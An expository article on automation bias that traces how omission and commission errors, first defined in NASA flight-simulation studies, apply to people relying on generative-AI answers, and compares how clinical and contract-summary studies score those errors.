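# Omission and commission errors in the use of generative AI

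## Omission and commission errors as first defined

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own checking. Aviation psychologists named it in the 1990s, when airliners already had computers that monitored the engines, planned the route and recommended actions to the crew. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites later cases outside aviation, among radiologists reading mammograms, medical students prescribing drugs with software support, and the operators of the Patriot missile system that hit two friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War.

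Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on incorrect output from the aid. Both terms refer to the person's mistakes. Information the aid leaves out is called missing content, and a user who notices the gap has not made an omission error.

The two categories suit a warning panel, which either shows a message or doesn't. Generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write answers that can mix true and false statements, leave out a needed point, or give most of the space to a minor one. Researchers have begun to run automation-bias experiments with these models, but it is not obvious that categories made for a warning panel will fit the errors people make when using written answers. That depends largely on what the people who defined the categories meant by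 them and how they counted errors.

### The definitions

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier, who collaborated with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago did most of the early work. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots, they and their colleagues use the term for omission and commission errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so the definition covers only errors caused by relying on automated cues in place of careful checking. It excludes, for example, the error of a pilot who checks every dial but misreads one.

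Skitka defines the two errors in *Automation*, the 1998 final report on a NASA research agreement. Users make an omission error when they "fail to notice a problem because an automated aid fails to detect it". They make a commission error when they obey the aid's instruction or alarm "at the expense of verifying it against other available information", or even though other sources contradict it.

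The wording for commission errors covers both people who follow the computer's recommendation without looking at the dials and people who follow it after seeing that the dials contradict it. Skitka's report returns to this difference after two experiments that establish how often the errors occur.

### Eighty students and a hundred events

People also miss things when they work without a computer, so Skitka first had to show that omission errors are linked to automation. Skitka presented the same events to two groups, one with an automated aid and one without, and counted the events each group missed.

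Eighty undergraduates flew a NASA flight simulation on a single screen. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. When their aircraft reached a red or blue marker on a map, they pressed the button of that colour. They also watched a set of gauges, pressing a gauge's button when it entered its red zone and a reset button when three went red together. A gauge returned to a safe value after ten seconds, and a student who had not responded by then missed the event. Across eight trials of a little over eight minutes each, the students faced 100 events.

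Half of the students worked with an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended the response. The aid was designed to fail on twelve events, giving no prompt on six and a wrong prompt on the other six. Skitka warned these students that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, and correctly told them that the gauges and the map were always right. Those instruments served as the reference, the independent source against which a user can check an aid.

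The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, although the instruments in front of them contradicted every one. Only one participant followed none of the wrong prompts, and 23% followed all six. Even so, the aided group averaged more correct responses over the whole session, 88.67 compared with 83.68.

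| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events with no prompt | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong prompt | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The labels describe what the aided group saw; the unaided group never had prompts. The figures for the six-event rows follow by subtraction from the reported means.)

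The omission result is firmer than the commission result because it has a control group. The unaided students received no prompts, so they could not make commission errors, and Skitka offers the 3.92 only as a baseline. The totals do allow an indirect comparison, since they imply that the unaided group got practically all of those six events right.

In the report's discussion of this study, Skitka wrongly gives the aided group a 65% accuracy rate on the six unprompted events. The group missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which is 59% accuracy. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), which describes the version published in a journal in November 1999, reports that the aided students missed 41% of unprompted events, the unaided students missed 3%, and the aided students erred 65% of the time when the prompt was false. The last figure matches 3.92 errors out of six, so Skitka almost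 certainly put the commission error rate in a sentence about omissions. The means are consistent, since the aided group's three partial scores add up to exactly 88.67.

In the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), participants with a very reliable but imperfect aid did better over all hundred events than participants without automation. The abstract states that those without automation outperformed those with the aid, but this is true only of the twelve events on which the aid failed. Users of the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the faulty ones. If those rates held, the aid would no longer give a net benefit once roughly one event in five was faulty, though people would presumably grow warier of an aid that failed so often.

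The students underestimated the aid but followed it anyway. On average, they guessed that it caught 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more errors, with correlations of .44 for omission errors and .66 for commission errors. These correlations are only suggestive, since they come from 39 people who filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

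Professional crews have not done obviously better. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a false message announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, then said on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Experience does not seem to reliably protect against these errors. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in Mosier's study of pilots, the more experienced ones were more susceptible to omission errors.

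### Telling people about the errors

In Skitka's second study, designed to look for remedies, 144 students did a shorter version of the same task, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. The task again included six unprompted events and six wrong prompts. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped to monitor and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every directive from the aid.

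The instructions also varied. One group was told that it could check the aid against the instruments, and another that it had to. A third group's instructions named omission and commission errors and explained how each comes about and how to avoid it.

Only this last treatment made a difference, and only to commission errors. Students who knew about the two errors followed 2.59 of the six wrong prompts on average, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary instructions and 3.31 for those told to verify. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six regardless of the instructions. Neither the second crew member nor the word "Verify" had any effect on either error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same conclusions in 2000.

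A likely reason is that forewarned people can be suspicious of a wrong prompt, but they can catch an unprompted event only by steadily scanning the instruments. A briefing before the task evidently does not make them do that. The improvement was also partial, since the best-trained group still obeyed 43% of the wrong prompts.

### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

The remaining three studies in Skitka's report return to the two ways a person can make a commission error. If people never consult the contrary evidence, they are failing in vigilance, and commission errors have much the same origin as omission errors. If they consult it but give it less weight because the other signal came from a computer, their judgement is distorted.

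Skitka removed the need to check the gauges by giving students a written scenario in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. She checked that the students understood what each source recommended and told them how often each was right. In the aircraft version, 70 students imagined a bang, a smell of smoke and a plane that handled badly. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student then made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, as the stated reliability of the two sources and the distance to the nearest airport changed. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1, so an average of zero meant no preference.

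The average was 0.01. It was −0.01 in a version about an overheating car, with 69 students, and 0.04 in one about a nuclear reactor, with 61. In the aircraft version, the students mostly followed the more reliable source, whether or not it was a computer. Skitka concludes that the students in the flight simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and judging them less trustworthy.

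In the car and reactor versions, one source recommended action while the other implied that all was well, and people leaned towards the source that recommended action. With the reactor, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The car version showed the same tendency only when stopping was safe. In the earlier experiments, the wrong prompts generally told students to act while the gauges implied doing nothing or something different, so some of the 3.92 may reflect a preference for action that has little to do with computers.

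The scenario studies are limited as evidence against discounting. The students were not flying an aircraft, and they were told that the gauges were right 90% of the time, so they did not have to do the hard part of judging reliability themselves. An average of zero can also hide people who lean in opposite directions. This happened in the aircraft version, where scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, with one cluster favouring the gauges and the other the computer.

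A later live simulation found people of both sorts. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, put 56 engineering students in charge of a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Students had to click on each reading to see it, so the logs recorded which readings each student had checked. An aid diagnosed faults for 42 of them. It was right eighteen times in a row and then wrong once, and 18 of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 correctly identified the same fault.

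Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the readings they needed, but the other 11 had opened every one. On Skitka's account, almost nobody should be in the second group. But the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had spent no longer on each reading than they did on ordinary faults, whereas those who caught it had slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people discount what they see and that others look without taking it in, as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and still pull out. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, though, most of the errors came from people who had not checked properly. The proportions clearly vary, and there is no settled figure.

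*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, had by then offered an account consistent with most of this. It connected the work on automation bias to older research on complacency, meaning the poorer detection of malfunctions by people who supervise a machine than by people who do the task by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both. An operator with several tasks shifts attention away from those the automation appears to be handling. If an event then occurs without an alert, the operator isn't watching for it and makes an omission error. If an alert is wrong, the operator misses or only half-reads the evidence against it and makes a commission error. The account also fits cases where operators look at information without taking it in, because they can look at a dial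 while their attention is elsewhere.

This account does not explain every finding. If the aided students in Skitka's first study had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not do so significantly. Jovchevski and colleagues also point to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in people who had only one task. Other cases look like plain deference. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI assistance. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, they abandoned their own correct judgement for a wrong one from the AI. They had attended to the evidence, since they had already judged it correctly. Still, an expert who is unsure of an estimate may reasonably trust a good system, and in 29 other cases switching to the AI's figure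 improved the result.

Jovchevski and colleagues call the two halves of this split weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people do not consult the contrary evidence, and in the strong form, they know of it but follow the aid anyway. Either form can produce omission or commission errors, because a person can neglect or override the instruments whether the aid gives a wrong prompt or none. Omission and commission errors therefore differ in what the aid did, though the person's thinking may be the same in both. The main reason to think the distinction still matters in practice is the training result, in which a warning helped with one type of error but not the other.

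### What the definitions assume

Skitka could report 2.44 misses out of six because the experimenters had scripted all 100 events in advance and training had fixed the right response to each. Without a list of this sort, it is impossible to tell what a person missed or how many chances they had to miss it. In a cockpit, the list comes from engineering and regulation. Someone who asks a chatbot for the main risks in a contract has no such list, and may be asking for that reason.

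The definitions also assume that a prompt is either present or absent, and they classify failures as omission or commission errors on that basis. They do not cover a prompt that is accurate but badly weighted, such as one that reports a trivial gauge reading in large letters and a serious one in small letters.

Following the computer against the gauges counts as an error only because the gauges were right. In the scenario studies, where the gauges could be as little as 50% reliable, siding with a computer that was right 90% of the time was sensible, and Skitka scored it as a preference. Jovchevski and colleagues make contrary evidence part of the definition of automation bias. In their account, a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the instruments shows automation bias, while one who has no contrary evidence available has only been misled. Someone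 with the expertise the role calls for must also be able to recognise the evidence as contradictory without unreasonable effort.

The last assumption, that each event gets one response, shows most clearly in the scoring. Pressing any button after an unprompted event, even the wrong one, did not count as an omission error, because it showed that the student had noticed something. A press that matched a wrong prompt counted as a commission error. These rules are reasonable for a flight simulator and mostly keep the two errors apart, but not always. Skitka mentions the case in which three gauges go red, the correct response is the reset button, and the aid tells the student to press a different one. A student who obeys presses the wrong button and also fails to press reset, which the aid did not call for, but the scoring records one commission error.

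## One partly correct answer scored two ways

In an invented example, a manager asks a model to summarise a supplier's contract that has twelve terms important to the manager's company. The summary covers ten of them, eight correctly. It gives the notice period for leaving the contract as 30 days instead of 90. It opens with a cap on the price but mentions only in its last line that the cap expires after a year. Both statements about the cap are true, but a hurried reader will probably think the cap is permanent. The summary omits two terms, automatic renewal and the limit on the supplier's liability. The manager notices that liability is missing, asks the model about it, and accepts the rest.

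The contract is the reference, and the manager could open it at any time. The example also keeps the original definitions' assumption of a complete list of events, but only by stipulating that twelve terms matter. It drops their assumptions of an all-or-nothing prompt and a single response.

### The model's faults and the manager's errors

| Terms | In the summary | Manager's response | Manager's error |
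|---|---|---|---|
| Eight terms | Correct | Accepts | None |
| Notice period | False content (30 days instead of 90) | Accepts | Commission error |
| Price cap | True, but the expiry comes last | Accepts | Unclear |
| Automatic renewal | Missing content | Does not notice | Omission error |
| Liability limit | Missing content | Asks about it | None |

The summary lacks two terms, but the manager makes only one omission error, because the question about liability dealt with the other gap. If the manager had also read the contract, the summary would have had the same faults, but the manager might have made no errors. The count of faults in the summary and the count of errors by the manager need separate names, but the literature often uses the same name for both.

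Much of the research on AI-generated text uses "omission" for missing content. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested models on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. They count an error of omission when a model fails to recommend an appropriate action and an error of commission when it recommends an inappropriate one. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. No doctor was using the answers, so these are not omission errors by Skitka's definition, which would mean that doctors had overlooked something. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, likewise scores answers to 60 clinical scenarios for "omission harm" and "commission harm". *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports higher omission rates than error rates for 29 of 30 models, and those omissions are also the models'.

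Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 physicians, in which omission has yet another meaning. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 often left out good recommendations it had given them, and Wu and colleagues say the doctors omitted these. This is nearly the reverse of Skitka's omission error, because the model did give the recommendations.

Skitka's meaning is still used alongside these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats both errors as the user's. So does *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies them to a language model that checks code for security flaws with the help of a scanning tool. The model is the user here, so it makes an omission error if it misses a flaw because the tool did not flag it. The error belongs to whoever relies on the aid, which is the manager in the contract example.

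False and missing content can be hard to tell apart. For an experiment in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) created some faulty answers by deleting an essential detail and smoothing the text around the gap. In one example, removing a condition turns an instruction to delete the inactive accounts from a database into an instruction to delete every account. They call this type of fault a "Crucial Omission", but a user who runs the command has followed a wrong instruction, which is a commission error. The contract summary would raise the same problem without its last line, because a scorer would have to decide whether it lacked the expiry date or made a false promise about the price.

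The form of the question also affects how an error is classified. *ContractEval* (2025) tests how well models find particular clauses in commercial contracts and measures how often they wrongly return "no related clause". The rate ranged from zero for one small model to over 30% for another. If the manager had asked whether the contract renews automatically and the model had answered that there was no such clause, the omission would have become a false statement. Believing it would have been a commission error, although the manager would still not know about the renewal.

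### Scoring the whole answer

Whole-answer scoring treats the manager's response as a single acceptance or rejection. The manager went ahead with a summary that contained an error, so the score is one commission error in one answer. This method does not count the missing renewal term or give credit for the question about liability. A manager who had asked nothing would get the same score, and so would one who had accepted a summary with ten false statements.

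The method suits AI that predicts a single label, which a person can accept or reject. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that earlier experiments typically used such systems. With written answers, they argue, the "unit of reliance" varies. Someone may believe one sentence and doubt the next, or trust an answer's general direction but question a particular fact.

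It is also unclear what counts as accepting a written answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 180 people and scored the same responses in two ways. Each participant read three answers from a chat assistant about everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each answer had three main paragraphs, and in two of the answers one paragraph broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one. Participants could declare the answer good enough to use or pick out the paragraphs they wanted changed. The experiment tested the effect of clarifying questions from the assistant, which half the participants had answered beforehand.

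| Answers with one planted error | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted the whole answer | 39% | 52% |
| Participant left the wrong paragraph unchanged | 57% | 66% |

The manager in the contract example asked a follow-up question, so by the rule in the first row, the manager did not accept the summary. Whole-answer scoring would then record no error. The same behaviour therefore produces one error or none, depending on whether a follow-up question counts as a rejection.

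The gap between the rows comes from people who, much like the manager, asked for a change but not in the paragraph that was wrong. They did this with 18% of the faulty answers in one group and 14% in the other. In both groups, that is about three in ten of the faulty answers for which people requested any change.

The choice of score also affected the study's result. Clarifying questions significantly raised acceptance of whole faulty answers, but acceptance of the faulty paragraphs rose less, and not significantly (p = .12). Acceptance of correct paragraphs rose significantly, from 81% to 88%. At least some of the whole-answer effect therefore seems to come from people becoming less inclined to change anything, right or wrong. Someone who saw only the first row might have concluded that the questions specifically weakened people's ability to spot errors.

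### Scoring each statement

Statement-level scoring gives a separate rate for each of the user's errors:

Commission rate = false statements accepted ÷ false statements shown

Omission rate = missing items left unnoticed ÷ missing items

The manager accepted the only false statement, so the commission rate is 1 of 1. One of the two missing terms went unnoticed, so the omission rate is 1 of 2. The price cap counts toward neither rate, because the summary includes it and makes no false statement about it. Whether it deserves its own category is a separate question.

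Both rates have the same form as the error counts in Skitka's flight simulation. Skitka planned the aid's failures in advance, and researchers who study language models can similarly plant errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen with a model they had instructed to give false information. They planted 11 errors in the article task and 20 in the trip task, then divided the number that remained in each person's final text by the number planted.

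That is close to the commission rate, but participants may not have seen every planted error. The model was instructed to bring up the trip errors when participants asked about the relevant topics, so someone who asked about fewer topics may have seen fewer errors and scored better without being more careful. A person who cut a false sentence to save space also gets the same credit as one who recognised it as false. Zheng and colleagues avoided this second problem by reading the 254 change requests their participants wrote. Without clarifying questions, participants identified the incorrect paragraph in 43% of faulty answers but named the actual error in only 38%, so some of them wanted the paragraph changed for another reason.

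Scorers need a similar rule for what counts as noticing a gap. The manager's question about liability plainly counts. A vaguer question, such as whether the summary has left anything out, is harder to score, and so is one the manager asks about every contract out of habit. The model's reply could also give the wrong liability limit, a second false statement for the manager to catch or accept. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliance on a chat model can unfold over many turns, so scorers also have to decide whether to stop scoring after the first answer or at the end of the conversation.

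We cannot tell from an omission rate alone whether the summary caused the oversight, because the rate also includes managers who would have missed the renewal term in the contract itself. To measure the summary's effect, a study would need a control group like Skitka's, in which managers read the contract without a summary.

### Choosing a denominator

Counting each term as one statement, the same manager and the same summary can produce at least four results.

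| Result | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 (100%) | False statements accepted | False statements shown |
| 1 of 10 (10%) | False statements accepted | All statements shown |
| 2 of 12 (17%) | False statements accepted and missing terms unnoticed | All terms that matter |
| 3 of 12 (25%) | The same, plus the misleading price cap | All terms that matter |

The 1 of 1 score measures vigilance by the share of false statements the manager fails to catch. With a single false statement, that share can only be 0% or 100%, so it is informative only over many answers.

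The 1 of 10 score depends on both how carefully the manager checks and how accurate the model is. Suppose a second manager receives a summary with five false statements out of ten and catches four of them. This manager also scores 1 of 10, but has a commission rate of 20% rather than the first manager's 100%. A more accurate model would lower the score without any change in how carefully people check. The score is still a sensible measure of how much of the information the manager took from the summary is wrong.

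The company might prefer 2 of 12, since it bears the consequences whether the summary misstated a term or left it out. Raising the count from 2 to 3 requires judging that the price cap misled the manager. We can't tell this from the manager accepting the summary, because a manager who read the last line carefully would have accepted it too.

The same choice affects published figures. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 clinical notes that GPT-4 wrote from consultation transcripts. They report a hallucination rate of 1.47%, because 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes had no support in the transcript. Their omission rate, which again refers to missing content, is 3.45%, because 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts were missing from the notes. The omission rate is a little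 over twice the hallucination rate, but the two rates have different denominators. Per note, there were about 3.8 missing sentences and 0.4 unsupported ones, a ratio of nine to one.

The denominator also affects which type of error seems more dangerous. Asgari and colleagues judge hallucinations more likely to cause harm because 44% of them were major, meaning that they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of omissions. That is true per error, but the 450 notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations.

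### A list of what the answer should have contained

A scorer can calculate the commission rate with only the summary and the contract, by checking each statement in the summary against the contract. The omission rate also requires a list of everything the summary should have contained, because a missing term leaves no statement to check. Wu and colleagues observe that a trusted but incomplete answer "looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

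The source document cannot serve as the list of what a summary should include, because a summary is supposed to leave most of it out. Asgari and colleagues divided the number of omissions by the number of sentences in the transcripts, which gave a lower omission rate than counting only the sentences that belonged in a note.

Contracts have something close to a general list. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), produced with The Atticus Project, a non-profit organisation of legal experts, covers 41 kinds of clause that lawyers look for when they review a contract. The list includes renewal terms and uncapped liability, so a manager who worked through it would probably have found both gaps in the summary. Applying the list is expensive. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training labelled 510 contracts under more than 100 pages of rules, and reviewers checked every label. Hendrycks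 and colleagues valued this work at over $2 million, or roughly $4,000 a contract.

The 41 kinds of clause are still not the same as the twelve terms that matter to this manager. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish finding clauses from advising a client about them, which depends on the client's industry, business model and appetite for risk. Choosing the twelve is advice, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about it. If another lawyer added three terms that the summary also lacked, and the manager had also missed them, the omission rate would rise from 1 of 2 to 4 of 5, while the commission rate would stay at 1 of 1.

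Sometimes the law supplies the list of what a summary must include. The EU's *Contract Summary Template* (2020), which telecoms providers fill in for their customers, has fixed headings that include price and "Duration, renewal and termination". Nkom's *Instructions for completing the contract summary template*, from Norway's communications regulator, call for any time-limited discounts and the main conditions for renewal. A summary that followed this template would have had to mention the automatic renewal, and a similar rule for price caps would have put the expiry next to the cap. The template has no heading for limits on liability, though, so the manager's other gap could have remained.

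Gringras, a physician, used clinical guidelines to list six to eight critical actions for each medical scenario. Wu and colleagues asked eight models for both good and bad recommendations, then merged similar ones to reduce 17,278 options to 4,249. Three physicians rated each option from 1 to 9, and an answer had an omission if it left out an option rated 7 or higher. The ratings fell within three adjacent points for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. However, because the options came from models, an action that none of the eight proposed could be missing from both the list and the answers being tested.

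A list helps only if the scorer goes through it item by item. In Gringras's study, the grading model tagged 329 answers as addressing every critical action, but for 98 of them the same evaluation had marked at least one action as missed.

Experimenters can avoid much of this work by deleting items from a good answer, much as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did. The deleted items then make up the list, so the omission rate doesn't cover anything the original answer had already left out. For a real contract, a lawyer who knows the company is probably the best person to draw up the list, but the lawyer would have to read the contract to do it, and the manager would then have little use for the model's summary.

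## The case for keeping the two categories

People who want to keep omission and commission errors as the only categories can concede that it is hard to list what a summary should contain. This makes some errors hard to count, but they can still belong to one of the two categories.

Their argument starts from the definitions, which describe what a person does with an aid. Skitka's wording requires an automated aid, someone who relies on it, and other information that this person could have used, but it doesn't require a warning panel. On this view, the definitions still apply when a contract replaces the gauges and a model's summary replaces the aid. A manager who never learns about the automatic renewal because the summary left it out is like a student whose aid gave no prompt when a gauge went red. A manager who enters a 30-day notice period in the diary because the summary misstated it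 is like a student who pressed the wrong button because the aid recommended it. Both managers could have opened the contract, just as both students could have looked at the gauges.

Another argument is that two categories are enough. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) connects the two errors to a distinction that Meyer, a researcher on warning systems, drew between compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means not acting when the system indicates that things are fine. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors. For any one thing the user ought to get right, the aid has either given a wrong signal or given none, so a user who defers too much can go wrong in only two ways. The obvious objection to this argument is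 the price cap in the contract summary, since every statement about it is true.

Keeping the two categories also lets researchers apply what they already know to generative AI, including Skitka's finding that naming the two errors in training reduced commission errors but did not change omission errors. Applying the categories to text would not be new, since Alberdi and colleagues count spell-checkers among alerting systems, along with collision warnings and control-room alarms.

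### Who uses the pair for language models

Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, applies the two categories unchanged to psychologists who use AI. The article is a commentary that draws largely on research from neighbouring fields. The language-model evidence it cites here is a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias when the model was wrong. That trial is evidence about commission errors.

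Van Zyl also uses "omissions" for content that AI tools leave out of clinical notes, but does not connect the two meanings. If missing content is like an alarm that fails to sound, a psychologist who signs the note without noticing the gap has made a classic omission error.

The older terms have already been applied to language models. *Black Box Warning* (2023), on using these models in infectious-disease consultation, predicted that automation bias would lead to errors of commission, such as starting antiretroviral therapy too early in a patient with HIV and a cryptococcal (fungal) infection.

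Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more careful in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They describe both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks, and specify that the automated systems in those studies did not use AI. For AI, they discuss only automation bias, and say that evidence of it in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. One of their main examples is an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Leaving a wrong suggestion uncorrected is a commission error, and participants did this more often when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Another example is a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot shifted their own opinions towards the model's. Neither category obviously covers this, because an opinion can't be checked against an instrument reading.

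### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments test the two categories most clearly when the model's recommendation is simply wrong, because the user then has one recommendation to accept or reject.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference material. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The others saw unaltered recommendations.

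Three physicians who did not know the participants' groups scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with planted errors averaged 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. On the top diagnosis alone, the groups scored 76.1% and 90.5%. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

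The averages appear to cover all six cases, three of which had no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap in top diagnoses was about 29 points on the three faulty ones. Some of that gap probably isn't automation bias. The comparison group had good advice, so its score doesn't show how physicians would do alone. If a physician would have missed the diagnosis anyway, correct advice could have helped, but the faulty advice did no harm. Skitka could separate these effects for unprompted events because half of her students had no aid.

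In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system that looks up and cites passages in guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA gave a wrong answer. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of those (35%).

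Skitka's students followed 65% of the wrong prompts they received. The physicians had committed themselves to an answer first, which probably made them harder to sway, so their lower figure isn't evidence of progress. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were selective about which advice they followed, because almost none would have kept their own answers if they had deferred blindly.

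The most important factor was whether the physician thought a cited source supported CORA's answer. Physicians who saw support for a wrong answer kept their own correct one in 8 of 23 decisions, while those who saw none kept it in 23 of 25. The numbers are small, and the experimenters did not control who saw support, so physicians who already doubted their own answer may have read the source more generously. The result still fits poorly with the old definition. Students in the flight simulation could check a prompt against gauges that were independent of the aid, whereas these physicians checked an answer against sources the aid had picked. A physician who reads the source, wrongly concludes that it supports the answer, and switches has made some effort to verify. This is still a commission error, because the physician's own first answer was evidence against the advice, but it differs from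 the error of a student who never looked at the gauges.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 people each answered ten reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on six and wrong on four. One group saw only the model's answer. The others also saw an explanation by the model, an explanation by an expert, or the probability that the model gave to each option.

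| What participants saw | Agreed with the model's right answers | Recovered from its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

To recover, a participant had to reject the model's wrong answer and choose the correct one. Even the best group failed to do so 52.5% of the time. The commission rate was lower than that, because the failures include people who rejected the model's answer and then picked a different wrong one. The study also had no unaided group, so it doesn't show how many of these questions people could answer alone.

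In a companion study by Cohen and colleagues, people worked out the missing panel of a visual pattern. A group without AI help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Groups with AI help recovered from between 16.2% and 37.5% of the AI's wrong predictions. That is roughly what one would expect if many participants couldn't solve the puzzles, so the poor recovery is weak evidence of bias.

A study of mammogram reading gives some support to the claim that the kind of aid does not matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the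 figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The aid supplied only a single category, with no prose, and people followed its wrong suggestions much as they follow a language model's. But none of the studies in the review directly tested whether the fluent language of generative models makes automation bias more likely. The claim remains an assumption until a study gives comparable people the same wrong advice both as a bare category and in fluent prose.

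Some research on errors in generated output measures neither category. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents to 24 and then 21 as the number of errors rose. The experiment measures how far errors put people off a tool, but not whether they would have caught an error, because each diagram counted as a success or a failure and participants never had to decide whether to accept one.

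| Study | Comparison without advice | Can it detect commission errors? | Can it detect omission errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka's flight simulation | Unaided group | Yes | Yes |
| Qazi and colleagues | None | Yes, mixed with the loss of good advice | No |
| Chanda and colleagues | Each physician's first answer | Yes | No |
| Cohen and colleagues, law-school test | None | Yes, as an upper limit | No |
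| Anthis and colleagues | Not applicable | No | No |

In the three experiments on language-model advice, the model always addressed the question, so no participant could overlook a problem because the model had not mentioned it. The experiments therefore support only the category of commission errors. Researchers could test for omission errors without much difficulty by deleting one serious diagnosis from an otherwise sound list and comparing physicians who receive that list with physicians who have no list.

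### Judging each part separately

A recommendation that is simply wrong closely resembles Skitka's wrong prompts, so the two categories fit it easily. The contract summary is harder to classify because it contains eight correct terms and one false one, and omits two. A refined version of the argument covers this case by applying the two categories to each part of an answer.

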